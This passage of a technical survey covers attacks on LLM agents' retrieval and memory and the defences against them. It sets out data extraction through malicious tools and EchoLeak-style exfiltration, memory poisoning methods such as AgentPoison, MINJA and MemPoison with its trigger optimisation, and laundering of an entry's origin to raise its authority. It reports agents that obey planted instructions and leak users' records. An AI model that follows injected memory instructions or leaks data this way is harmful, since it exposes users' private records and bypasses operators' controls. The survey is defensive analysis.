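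The models output nearly every record that the searches retrieved. Thirty requests could have retrieved up to 120 different health records, but the searches overlapped so much that they retrieved only 55. Attackers can reduce this overlap by adding different product terms to their requests to the shopping agent. With 50 requests, this raised the number of distinct records retrieved from 35 to 84, although the model didn't output all of them.

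Part of the difference between the agents came from how they searched. The health agent used edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers switched it to cosine similarity, the 30 requests extracted 20 records with one embedding model and 27 with another, down from 50 with edit distance.

In both agents, all users shared one memory. Each agent was authorised to read every record, so a permission check on the agent would not have blocked any of these requests. The researchers acknowledge that a separate memory for each user would limit the attack.

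### Extraction when every user has a separate memory

Gao and colleagues tested agents that keep a separate memory for each user, so one user's questions can't reach another user's records. Their attacker instead runs a tool that the victim's agent calls, such as a weather service. The agent's software searches the memory for entries similar to each new input, including the tool's responses, so the attacker can influence which memories it finds. An injected instruction then makes the model include those memories in its next call to the tool. The attack doesn't break user isolation, because the agent reads only the memory of the user it is serving.

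The main test used a memory of 200 medical records and the model GPT-5-mini.

| User requests that called the malicious tool | Where the instruction remained | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nowhere between requests | 80.0% |
| 1 | In the current conversation | 14.0% |
| 5 | In the current conversation | 25.0% |
| 20 | In the current conversation | 47.0% |
| 1, then 200 everyday questions | In long-term memory | 76.5% |

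The last result depends on planting an entry in the agent's memory, which tighter write permissions might prevent. The others require only a tool the agent already uses.

Gao and colleagues also adapted three older attacks to work through a tool. With 200 requests, these extracted between 3.0% and 30.0% of the records. The older attacks sent the instruction and the search phrase together, so the instruction affected every embedding and different searches kept returning the same records. The new attack sends the instruction once and then only search phrases, chosen to lead away from records already extracted.

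On test installations of two agent platforms, Dify and Coze, the new attack extracted 29.5% to 67.5% of the records. Two defences were only partly effective. Telling the model never to send private data to tools cut the rate from 80.0% to 32.5%, and having another model screen the tool's responses cut it to 54.0%. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both sets of experiments, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents, but the route through the tool doesn't depend on a particular model.

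### What each remedy changes

These attacks are possible when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to malicious text and has a way to send data out, a combination Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta" in a blog note on EchoLeak. Narrower read permissions limit the private data the agent can access, and output restrictions limit how it can send data out. No experiment has compared the remedies across all these cases, so the entries in the table are inferences from how each attack worked.

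| Remedy | Clerk questions the payroll agent | E-mail attack like EchoLeak | Questions to a shared memory | Malicious tool, separate memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated user token | Cuts reach from 2,000 chunks to 50 | Already in effect | Stops it if each record names its owner | Already in effect |
| Intersected rights | Cuts reach to 40 | Helps if the agent's role is narrower than the user's | Adds little to the token | Helps if the agent's role excludes some memories |
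| Access limited to one task | Cuts reach to what the task needs | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to extract | Leaves less to send |
| Query limit | Slows bulk copying | Little effect | Slows bulk copying | Slows it, unless the instruction persists |
| Output restrictions | Little effect, because the reply goes to the clerk | Stops it if no exit remains | Little effect | Stops it if memories can't enter tool calls |

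### Reducing what the agent can reach

According to Microsoft, Copilot already searched with the user's rights, so EchoLeak shows how delegated identity performs under attack. Delegated identity didn't prevent the theft, but it limited the loss to what one victim could read. In the imaginary company, that would be 50 chunks for the clerk and 9,000 for the finance director. If the director used the payroll agent with intersected rights, the limit would be 2,000. A general assistant like Copilot has no narrow role of its own, so intersecting its rights with the user's would barely lower the limit.

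Limiting access to the files one task needs can reduce the loss further. If the director asks about one employee's overtime, the software could open only that employee's twelve payslips and close them when the task ends. It has to set this limit before the model reads any outside text; otherwise, an attacker's e-mail could influence which files the task seems to need. The limit also doesn't protect chat history already in the model's input, which EchoLeak could take.

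An administrator can take the cruder step of excluding a site from Copilot's index for all users. Microsoft's documentation explains how to do this for sites with payroll, personnel or financial data. Ravia writes that no setting could have prevented EchoLeak, but excluding a site should have reduced the data exposed to the attack. However, Copilot can no longer use an excluded site to answer legitimate questions.

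Tools need their own access limits. Gao and colleagues recommend classifying memories by sensitivity and giving each tool only the ones its job requires. A weather service, for example, would receive a place name but not a medical history. They didn't test this, but a fixed rule in the software would not depend on the model recognising an attack. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the protocol, likewise recommends verified identities and narrow authorisation for each connection.

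Delegated tokens can be a risk if the agent sends them to the wrong recipient. Gao and colleagues point out that a token may contain the user's identity, so a malicious tool that receives it can sort stolen records by person. The payroll agent should send the clerk's token to the database but not to outside tools.

Query limits leave the readable set unchanged and restrict how fast anyone can copy it. If each query returns at most k entries, n queries can expose at most

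n × k

entries. Suppose the payroll agent uses its service account and retrieves five chunks per question. The clerk would need at least 392 questions to copy the 1,960 forbidden chunks, or 20 days at 20 questions a day. The overlap between searches would make it slower still. But a colleague's payslip might take only one question, and EchoLeak needed only one suitable question from the victim.

An attack can also get around a limit on tool calls. Gao and colleagues found that common agent frameworks allow 5 to 20 calls per user request. Their attack stayed below the limit on each request and resumed when the user asked the next question.

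### Closing the ways out

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier that missed the EchoLeak e-mail was probabilistic. Software that refuses to load images from outside addresses is deterministic, because it blocks them whatever the model writes.

However, the guarantee covers only the exits the rule describes. The EchoLeak attack got past a link filter that didn't recognise every format and a list of approved domains that included a forwarding service. A company therefore has to check whether an approved service can pass data to someone else. Showing replies as plain text, with no images or active links, would remove those two exits but make the assistant less convenient. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the attack, also recommends output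 sandboxing, which restricts what a reply can do.

Microsoft relies on the user's consent for actions that an agent can't do without, such as sending e-mail. Copilot can draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. This protects data only if the user reads the draft closely enough to notice what shouldn't be there.

These controls don't help when the attacker is the person asking, because the agent has to answer that person. A filter can inspect the answer, but it has to catch paraphrased information as well as copied wording. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked copied phrases of eight words or more. Verbatim copying of longer passages fell to 0.0%, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Screening the questions is also unreliable. In one system they review, a model blocked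 extraction requests in English but let 7.5% of leaks through in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

In the survey, adaptive attackers recovered protected data in 38% of the studies that measured copied text in answers, compared with 4% of those that measured whether a system blocked access. The 38% figure comes from about eight studies, and few studies of either kind tested adaptive attackers, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The results still suggest that keeping a colleague's payslip out of the clerk's search is safer than trying to remove its contents from the answer.

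## Write permissions and the poisoning attacks they stop

In *Isolated but Exposed*, an agent made a single request to a malicious tool, and the tool's instruction ended up in the agent's long-term memory. Because of that instruction, the agent went on leaking a user's records throughout 200 everyday questions. Read permissions don't help here, since the agent is allowed to read its own memory. Write permissions apply earlier, when someone tries to add the instruction to memory.

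### Five rights instead of one

A company can grant "write access" as a single permission, but it covers five rights that allow different kinds of damage.

- Insert adds a new entry. An attacker could use it to add a false refund policy.
- Update changes the text of an existing entry. An attacker could alter the pay date on a page that both of the imaginary company's agents use, and the page would keep its title, source and readers.
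- Delete removes an entry. Once the real refund policy is gone, a false one has no competition in the search.
- Changing metadata alters details such as an entry's date, source or importance. In memory systems that favour recent or important entries, this can push a false entry up the ranking.
- Changing permissions alters who may read or write an entry. An attacker could open a payslip to the support agent, or make a customer's message readable by the payroll agent.

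Many vector databases combine insert and update in one operation, the upsert, which adds an entry or overwrites the one with the same identifier. An agent that should only add entries could overwrite existing ones by reusing their identifiers. The server can prevent this by generating the identifiers itself.

An agent that only answers questions needs none of the five rights. To answer a customer, the support agent searches its 500 chunks and passes text to the model, and neither step changes the store. Some memory systems record when an agent last used an entry, but the database can do that on its own. The company could divide the rights like this:

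| Principal | Rights over company documents | Rights over the support agent's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent without memory | None | None |
| Support agent with memory | None | Insert |
| Program that loads documents | Insert, update, delete | None |
| Administrators' permission service | Change permissions | Change permissions |

When a customer changes their mind about refunds, the agent can add a new note, and the server can mark the old one as replaced. The old note remains available in case the new one turns out to be false.

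### Why the server has to set the labels

Every entry needs labels that record its owner and permitted readers. If the agent supplies these labels, anyone who can influence the agent can also influence the labels. For example, a customer's message might cause the agent to save a note as company policy that every agent can read. The agent should therefore supply only the text, and the server should fill in the owner, time and readers from the verified login.

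Lin and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on every entry m in the memory:

src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(m), m, t) = 1

Here src(m) is the principal the entry came from, ⊥ means the source is missing, and t is the time of writing. The function auth verifies the source, ties it to this write and applies the policy in force at t. The system has to evaluate the policy itself and can't rely on an approval flag in the entry.

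This condition works only if the server names the right source. When the support agent saves a sentence from a supplier's web page, the server could name either the agent or the supplier as the source. Only the agent is allowed to insert notes, so if the server names the agent, the supplier's text passes the check.

### Attackers with direct access to the store

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumes that the attacker can write to the database. It uses an optimised phrase, the trigger, to make the search return the planted entries whenever a query contains it. According to Lin and colleagues, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, which would be fewer than ten chunks in the imaginary company's store.

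Write permissions stop this kind of attack. Customers and outside authors don't have write permission, so the database rejects their entries regardless of content. An attacker would have to steal the login of a principal that does have it, which is a good reason to grant write permission to very few principals.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AgentPoison works through conversation alone, adapting the attack for a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. When the software stored conversations word for word, 43 to 72% of queries containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer. With A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, three memory systems that extract and rewrite facts before storing them, the rate fell to between 0 and 31%. These systems often dropped the trigger as irrelevant, reworded it or stored it separately from the false claim.

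### Attackers who only talk to the agent

MINJA, an attack from 2025, uses only ordinary queries. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent through a chain of reasoning to a wrong conclusion, and gradually shortens the prompts. The agent then saves the faulty reasoning as a record of its own work. The attack can harm other users only if they share a memory with the attacker, as all customers of the support agent would if it kept one set of notes.

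A write permission would not block MINJA's entry, because the support agent is allowed to insert notes and the request carries the agent's valid login. The company could withdraw that permission, but then the agent would have no memory.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, MINJA was less effective than one would expect from its access. It produced the attacker's answer for 6 to 45% of the targeted queries with word-for-word storage and 1 to 26% with the three memory systems. It was also easy to notice, since the personal assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 46% with word-for-word storage. Accuracy fell because harmless queries also retrieved the planted records.

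Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, MemPoison, to survive the rewriting. It also works only through conversation, with no right to insert, edit or delete entries. A language model writes a sentence in which the trigger and the false claim depend on each other, so the memory system tends to keep them together. The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because rewriting usually preserves names. An optimisation program then looks for trigger words that make two quantities small:

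spread = average of ‖E(tᵢ) − μ‖²

overlap = average of max(0, δ − ‖E(tᵢ) − cₙ‖)

Each tᵢ is a text containing the trigger, E(tᵢ) is its embedding, and μ is the mean of those embeddings. Each cₙ is the centre of a cluster of ordinary texts, and δ is the distance the attacker wants to keep from these centres. If the spread is small, a query with the trigger lands near the planted entry. If the overlap is small, ordinary queries rarely retrieve that entry, so users are less likely to notice anything wrong.

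The attacker planted one entry among 2,000 harmless ones in a single turn of conversation. Across the three agents and three memory systems, 91 to 100% of attempts stored the trigger and the claim in memory, and 77 to 95% of queries with the trigger got the attacker's answer. Accuracy on ordinary questions was close to what it was without an attack. The attack's main limitation is that the victim's query has to contain the trigger, though an attacker can hide it in a document that the victim asks the agent to read.

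The attack's success rate depends heavily on which model decides what to store. On Hermes, an open-source agent whose model chooses its own memories, the attack succeeded every time with three of seven models but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. When a separate memory system did the writing and Claude only used the results to answer, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, so Claude was much better at refusing to store the false claim than at rejecting it later.

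### Attackers who write a web page or an e-mail

The agent also saves some of what it reads in web pages, e-mails, files and tool results, so anyone who writes that text can poison the memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark for such attacks with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The paper tests two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

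An agent can write to its memory in four ways: obeying an explicit request to remember something, applying a standing policy such as "save relevant information", summarising a conversation that has grown too long, or turning a finished task into a reusable procedure (a skill). The six attack classes exploit these routes. In the table, "written" is the percentage of attacks that got the malicious instruction into memory. "Followed" is the percentage of those stored instructions that affected the agent's behaviour in a later session.

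| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: written | Hermes: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Gives a command that takes effect when the user says yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeats a claim so that it survives summarising | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a false fact that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
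| Imitates the record of a successful past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Adds a harmful step to a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The headline attack success rate of 50.46% is the mean of the two agents' average rates of writing an attack to memory. The second headline figure, 41.05%, is the mean of their average rates of following an attack once it was in memory, so it excludes attacks that were never written. Neither figure is the share of all attacks that had a later effect. Multiplying the two rates for each attack class and averaging the products gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

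Hermes was more vulnerable than OpenClaw because it writes and reads its memory more freely. It summarises after only 2,200 characters and loads its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model runs a search.

Write permissions would have blocked few of these entries, because the agent wrote them itself. Skills are an exception. OpenClaw can't create them, so the attack on skills couldn't reach its memory. A company could get the same protection on Hermes by denying the agent permission to insert skills while still letting it write ordinary notes.

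Dash and colleagues also tested four defences against prompt injection. "Open" attacks contain wording that a filter might recognise, such as a command to remember something. "Disguised" attacks look like ordinary facts, records or tasks.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Open attacks detected | Disguised attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
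| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

Adapting three of the prompt-injection defenses to memory poisoning raised PIGuard's detection rate to 47.7% but lowered PromptArmor's to 61.6%. CommandSans improved most, detecting 61.0% of attacks and flagging only 8.7% of harmless inputs. All three still missed more than half of the disguised attacks.

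Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, simulated an office assistant that receives e-mails and calendar invitations. They ran 16 attack scenarios against five memory designs, testing each design with four models. Before each attack, the memory held a working week of harmless events. In many of the test cases, they gave the agent the attacker's text in a block marked as untrusted, instead of letting it find the text with a tool.

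The agents stored the malicious content in about 98% of tests, since most of them save nearly everything they receive. The average activation rate, or how often the memory changed what the agent did, was about 60%. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL running on Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL treats memories as examples of earlier work rather than as facts.

The PromptArmor filter, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts. Another filter, DataFilter, caught no messages of either kind.

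### From a stored entry to a harmful action

A false entry does no harm until the agent retrieves it and acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured storage, retrieval and action separately over 155 task sequences. The attacker added text to one tool result, usually in the first task, and did nothing further. The agent then continued its ordinary work, saving each task to one of five memory systems.

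The table covers sequences of 3 to 35 tasks from a single domain, such as banking or travel, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. The fraction of later tasks affected is the product of the previous two columns.

| Memory system | Attacks written to memory | Later tasks that retrieved the entry | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
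| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti and A-MEM stored the attack almost equally often, but A-MEM retrieved it in nearly three times as many later tasks. Graphiti keeps full records but returns short facts about how things are related. In one case Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the attacker's text. A benchmark that counted only successful writes would have shown almost no difference between the two systems.

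In the optimised attack, a language model revised the attacker's text after seeing how each memory system handled earlier versions. With Letta, the share of retrievals the agent acted on rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the store already held about 50 earlier conversations and the tasks came from several domains, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system. But with Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences. An attack that affects few tasks can still do damage if one of them is a bank transfer.

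The poison also spread within an agent's own memory. After acting on the false entry, the agent sometimes saved a record of its actions, which repeated the attacker's instruction. Of the tasks that retrieved poison under the optimised attack on A-MEM, 13% retrieved only these copies, and another 50% retrieved both the original and copies. Deleting only the original entry therefore leaves much of the problem in place.

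### Holding entries back for review

When an agent is allowed to write to the database, the company needs to check what it writes. One approach is to let only one program, the sole writer, insert records, while agents can only send it proposals. This doesn't by itself filter out false proposals, but it gives the company one place to run checks that a manipulated agent can't skip.

The write gate in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) can allow a proposal, reject it, quarantine it or rewrite it. Quarantine keeps the entry but makes it inactive, so an administrator can restore a useful note that the gate wrongly held back. Until then, the agent has to work without it. Rewriting lowers the entry's trust score and adds a warning that the content is unverified. It leaves the original instruction in the text, so an agent could still ignore the warning and follow the instruction.

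A person can also approve entries. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, a 2025 system in which people audit proposed memories before the agent can rely on them. But if the support agent writes 1,000 notes a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take more than eight hours. Approval makes more sense for skills and for rules that affect every customer, which are fewer and can do more damage. Reviewers may also approve a plausible false fact if they have no way to check it.

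### Screening what an entry contains

Automatic screening is cheaper, but its success depends on how the attacker distributes the harmful content. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shares its name with Wang and colleagues' attack, tested 1,227 cases on ten models. Some attacks use one plainly harmful entry. Others split the harm across several plausible entries, such as one note that mentions a supplier's new accounts office and another that gives its bank details. Dormant attacks use an entry that matters only during a particular task, such as writing the monthly report.

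The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response.

| Check | All attacks | Single entry | Split across entries | Dormant | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge before writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
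| Standard filter for improbable wording | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Several checks, at writing and retrieval | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

A check at the time of writing runs on each note before the related notes arrive or the target task comes up, so there is little basis for refusing a split or dormant attack. The accuracy column may also understate the checks' drawbacks. The runs behind it contained no injected memory, so they don't show how often a consistency check would refuse a genuine change, such as a customer's new address.

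In Wang and colleagues' tests, too, filters for improbable wording reduced accuracy too much for the protection they gave. Tightening the filter from its loosest to its strictest setting cut the success rate of the team's attack from 88% to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 86% to 71%.

Torres and colleagues designed three write policies under the name AM-Sentry. The middle one asks a language model to score each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on four properties, then calculates

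usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

danger = type × (1 − origin)

The policy admits a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its danger is below 0.6. Danger is the type score multiplied by one minus the origin score. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted e-mail has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from such an e-mail has a danger of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the policy refuses it. But contact details have a type score of 0.1, so a false address from the same sender has a danger of 0.08 and passes if its usefulness is above 0.4. One of the test attacks was similar and introduced a supposed colleague who should receive copies of the company's proposals. With GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this policy still admitted at least 70% of the poisoned memories.

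The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the message manipulated the first. With three of the models, it cut the average share of poisoned memories that were admitted to 15%, but with Llama 3.1 8B the share was still 77%. Screening memories again at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama.

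The strictest policy or the retrieval screen generally lowered the overlap between the A-Mem agent's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell more for ExpeL as the policies became stricter. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### What screening costs when nobody attacks

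Most of what an agent saves is harmless, so false alarms matter even when they are rare. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured them on five long conversations that contained no attacks. One defence used the agent's own model to check whether each message looked suspicious before saving anything from it. It wrongly blocked 9 of 2,250 messages and used 1.5% more tokens.

A filter that checked memories when the agent retrieved them was less accurate. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it checked and withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories and found that the content justified dropping only two. The filter received only a short extract, without the original message or the user's question, and could reject the same memory each time the agent retrieved it.

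Neither defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the study was too small to detect a loss of one or two percentage points. Bhowmik didn't test whether either would stop an attack.

A gate that can also withdraw existing entries can do more harm than wrongly rejecting a new one. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a gate that scored new claims partly by whether they mentioned people and things already in memory. It rejected none of 122 poisoned claims, and only three after repairs. All the poisoned claims used familiar names, while only 53% of the names in the true answers were already in memory, so a false claim could score higher than a true one that was new to the system. In the same run, the gate marked existing claims as out of date 123 times, and some of those claims were true. A gate that could only refuse new entries would have left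 those true claims in place.

An entry's origin can be a better guide to its trustworthiness than its wording. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a gate that considered origin cut the success rate of injected memories from about 79% to zero, because it scored all of them below its trust threshold.

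## Recording where an entry came from and limiting what it can cause

The support agent may add notes to its memory, so the database accepts a note from it even if the content came from a customer. To limit how that content can affect the agent later, the company has to record where it came from, in a protected origin label, as well as who saved the note. The server uses the origin label to derive an integrity label, which sets how far the entry may influence the agent's actions. Separate audience labels govern who may read an entry.

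### A note is only as trustworthy as its weakest source

Agents often combine several texts into one note, so the server needs a rule for labelling the result. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, apply the rule to each claim in a memory:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source), over every source that supports the claim

The PPMF system has six levels of authority, from lowest to highest: unknown sources, external content, trusted tools, the user's history, things the user has confirmed, and the system itself. Before each tool call, a fixed program compares the authority of the supporting memories with the risk of the call. External content is enough to support reading a page, but sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires the user's confirmation.

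Here is how the rule would apply to a refund at the imaginary company.

1. A customer writes, "Your manager already approved my refund. Please send it to my new card." The message came through the public chat, so the server labels it external.
2. The server looks up the logged-in customer's order and finds a price of $180. It labels this result as coming from a trusted tool.
3. The agent saves a note: "Manager approved refund of $180 to new card." The price keeps the order system's label. The approval and the card number rest only on the customer's message, so they stay external.
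4. A week later, the customer asks where the money is. The search returns the note, and the model proposes a refund of $180 to the new card.
5. The program sees that a payment needs confirmed support and that the approval and the card have only external support. It blocks the refund and asks a member of staff.

In PPMF, the user is the person the agent works for, and the agent gives weight to what they say. The support agent mostly talks to customers, so the company can't copy PPMF's levels unchanged. The agent can take a customer's word that they prefer store credit, but not that a manager approved a refund.

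### How summaries lose the label

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries preserve this distinction. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, such as the user's home city, but the user stated it in only one of them. In the other, it came from a tool result or the assistant, and the user never confirmed it. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

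In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model saved some unconfirmed claims as facts about the user, or as the user's own wishes or decisions. In the other one, it saved none of the unconfirmed claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 8.2% with their source and 17.8% without it, so about two-thirds of the saved claims lost their source.

When a memory gave no sign of its source, models carried out 50.3% of the actions that the source didn't permit and 49.4% of those it did. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced the rate for forbidden actions to only 40.5%. A separate label reduced it to 5.8%, while the rate for permitted actions rose to 53.9%. Even with the label, GPT-5.4 mini carried out 33.1% of the forbidden actions, because nothing forced it to obey the label.

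### Laundering through tools and false agreement

An attacker can exploit this loss. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses the term "laundering" for hiding an entry's untrusted origin while keeping its effect. Summarising is one of three laundering methods the paper covers.

Another attack uses a trusted tool that repeats the attacker's text. For example, the support agent might send a customer's message to the company's translation service and save the result as output from a trusted tool. The content still comes from the customer, even though the connection to the service is genuine.

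The third method is to plant several entries that agree. If one e-mail, one web page and one chat message all give the same new bank account for a supplier, a system that counts matching entries may accept the account as confirmed, even though one attacker wrote all three.

### What the separation theorem proves

Louck's definition of a vulnerable defence covers all three methods. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to entry x, on a scale from untrusted through agent to trusted. Let τ be any sequence of the three laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some entry and some sequence,

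D(τ(x)) > D(x)

In other words, the attacker can raise an entry's authority without approval from anyone entitled to give it.

Louck described an agent's memory in TLA+, a language for specifying systems so that a program can check every state they can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and one safety condition. An untrusted entry must never cause a consequential action, such as a payment, unless two independent trusted principals support it or the user approves that action. The checker established three results for this model:

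- A defence is unsafe if it judges an entry by its content, or by a record of its ancestry that rewriting can erase. The attacker writes an untrusted entry, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on the paraphrase.
- Without an origin label set at the time of writing, the system can reach an unsafe state.
- With such a label and the two-principal rule, all 3,270 reachable states are safe.

The checker also confirmed that no single step breaks a stronger condition that implies safety. Louck argues by hand that this extends the result to any number of entries and sessions.

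The proof assumes that the server assigns every origin correctly, based on the authenticated channel the text arrived through, and that the attacker can't forge labels or control the user's approvals. Given these assumptions, the third result follows almost directly, because paraphrasing changes only the text and the ancestry record, and the defence reads neither. The theorem is most useful for showing that an attacker still has to break the labelling, two independent trusted principals or the approval channel.

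The first result doesn't rule out every defence based on ancestry. Lin and colleagues note that MemLineage, one such system, offers a guarantee if its estimates of which texts influenced an entry stay above a threshold. Louck's attack makes that condition fail.

### How TMA-NM ties authority to origin

Louck's own defence, TMA-NM, follows the safe design in four steps.

1. When an entry arrives, a monitor sets its authority from its channel. Untrusted content can't cause actions, the agent's own notes can inform it, and content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action.
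2. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. The monitor can't see inside a tool, so it gives the output the lowest label among the inputs to the call.
3. Before a consequential action, the monitor checks whether untrusted memory supplied the value that matters, such as the recipient of a payment. If so, the action needs support from two independent trusted principals or a single-use approval from the user for that tool, value and amount.
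4. The monitor records each decision in a log where later changes are detectable.

In the refund example, the new card number came from the customer, so the monitor would stop the payment. A manager could approve this exact refund, but changing the card afterwards would cancel the approval.

The rule for tools can mark too much or too little as untrusted. If a customer types an order number, the whole order record becomes untrusted, even if it is correct. But if the customer wrote "refund approved" in the delivery notes last week, a lookup that starts from trusted inputs can return those words as trusted. The company would have to label free-text fields separately from the price and date.

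The two principals also have to be independent. In a test with three models, attackers who took over one principal never succeeded, while those who took over two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Two principals that shared a data source were just as easy to exploit when the monitor counted them separately, but the attack failed when the monitor treated them as one.

### What the benchmark measured

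Louck compared TMA-NM with four alternatives on eight models from six companies. The direct attack stored the malicious text unchanged, and the laundered attacks used the three methods above. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the attacker's action went ahead, then the percentage of legitimate actions that went ahead without anyone having to confirm them.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attacks | Legitimate, with two trusted principals | Legitimate, without them |
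|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracking ancestry | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Controls for a single session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Two of the defences had the same 68% as no defence, so they did nothing to stop laundered attacks. Louck implemented a version of each type of defence rather than running the original products. The single-session version assumes that stored memory is clean, so its failure here is unsurprising.

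TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts for each laundering method. However, the benchmark gave the monitor the correct channel for every entry, so this result shows that the rule works when the channel labels are correct. The benchmark did not test whether a company can label entries correctly.

A test on Mem0, which stored its entries in the vector database Qdrant, was closer to normal use. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, so the monitor kept the labels in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of runs without the defence and in none with it. Each version completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

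Louck's "full legitimate utility" is the 100% in the fourth column, which covers only actions supported by two independent trusted principals. Under TMA-NM, every legitimate action without that support needed the user's confirmation. If a customer is the only source for a new card number, every refund to that card would need confirmation. Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources exist in practice. The defence also doesn't apply to answers, so a false note can still mislead a customer even if it can't trigger a payment.

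### Finding out what a summary came from

A summary can inherit the lowest label among its source texts only if the server knows which texts went into it. The safest approach is to give every memory from a session the lowest label of anything the agent read in that session. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls this sound but impractical for interactive agents. When Zhan and colleagues tested a similar rule, it cut forbidden actions to 5.1% but also cut permitted ones to 5.1%.

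Labelling each memory separately is more practical. In Zhan and colleagues' full test, a model identified the message that best supported each memory, and a fixed rule labelled the memory according to the sender's role. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while permitted ones barely changed, from 139 to 140. But *AgentKernel* warns that an attacker can write text that obscures which passage a memory came from, so the memory may get too high a label. The histories Zhan and colleagues used didn't include text designed to do this.

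As with read permissions, refusing by default protects against missing labels but not against false ones. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the origin records, PPMF still blocked every attack but completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they labeled 10% of risky actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

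A search that misses a relevant memory can also block legitimate work. In a test with 20 irrelevant memories added, PPMF completed 79.4% of legitimate actions when the search returned 10 memories and 99.0% when it returned 20. The smaller search often missed the memory that recorded the user's confirmation.

### False permissions without an attacker

An agent can also give itself false authority through ordinary mistakes. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested this without any planted entries. "Endogenous" means the error arises inside the system.

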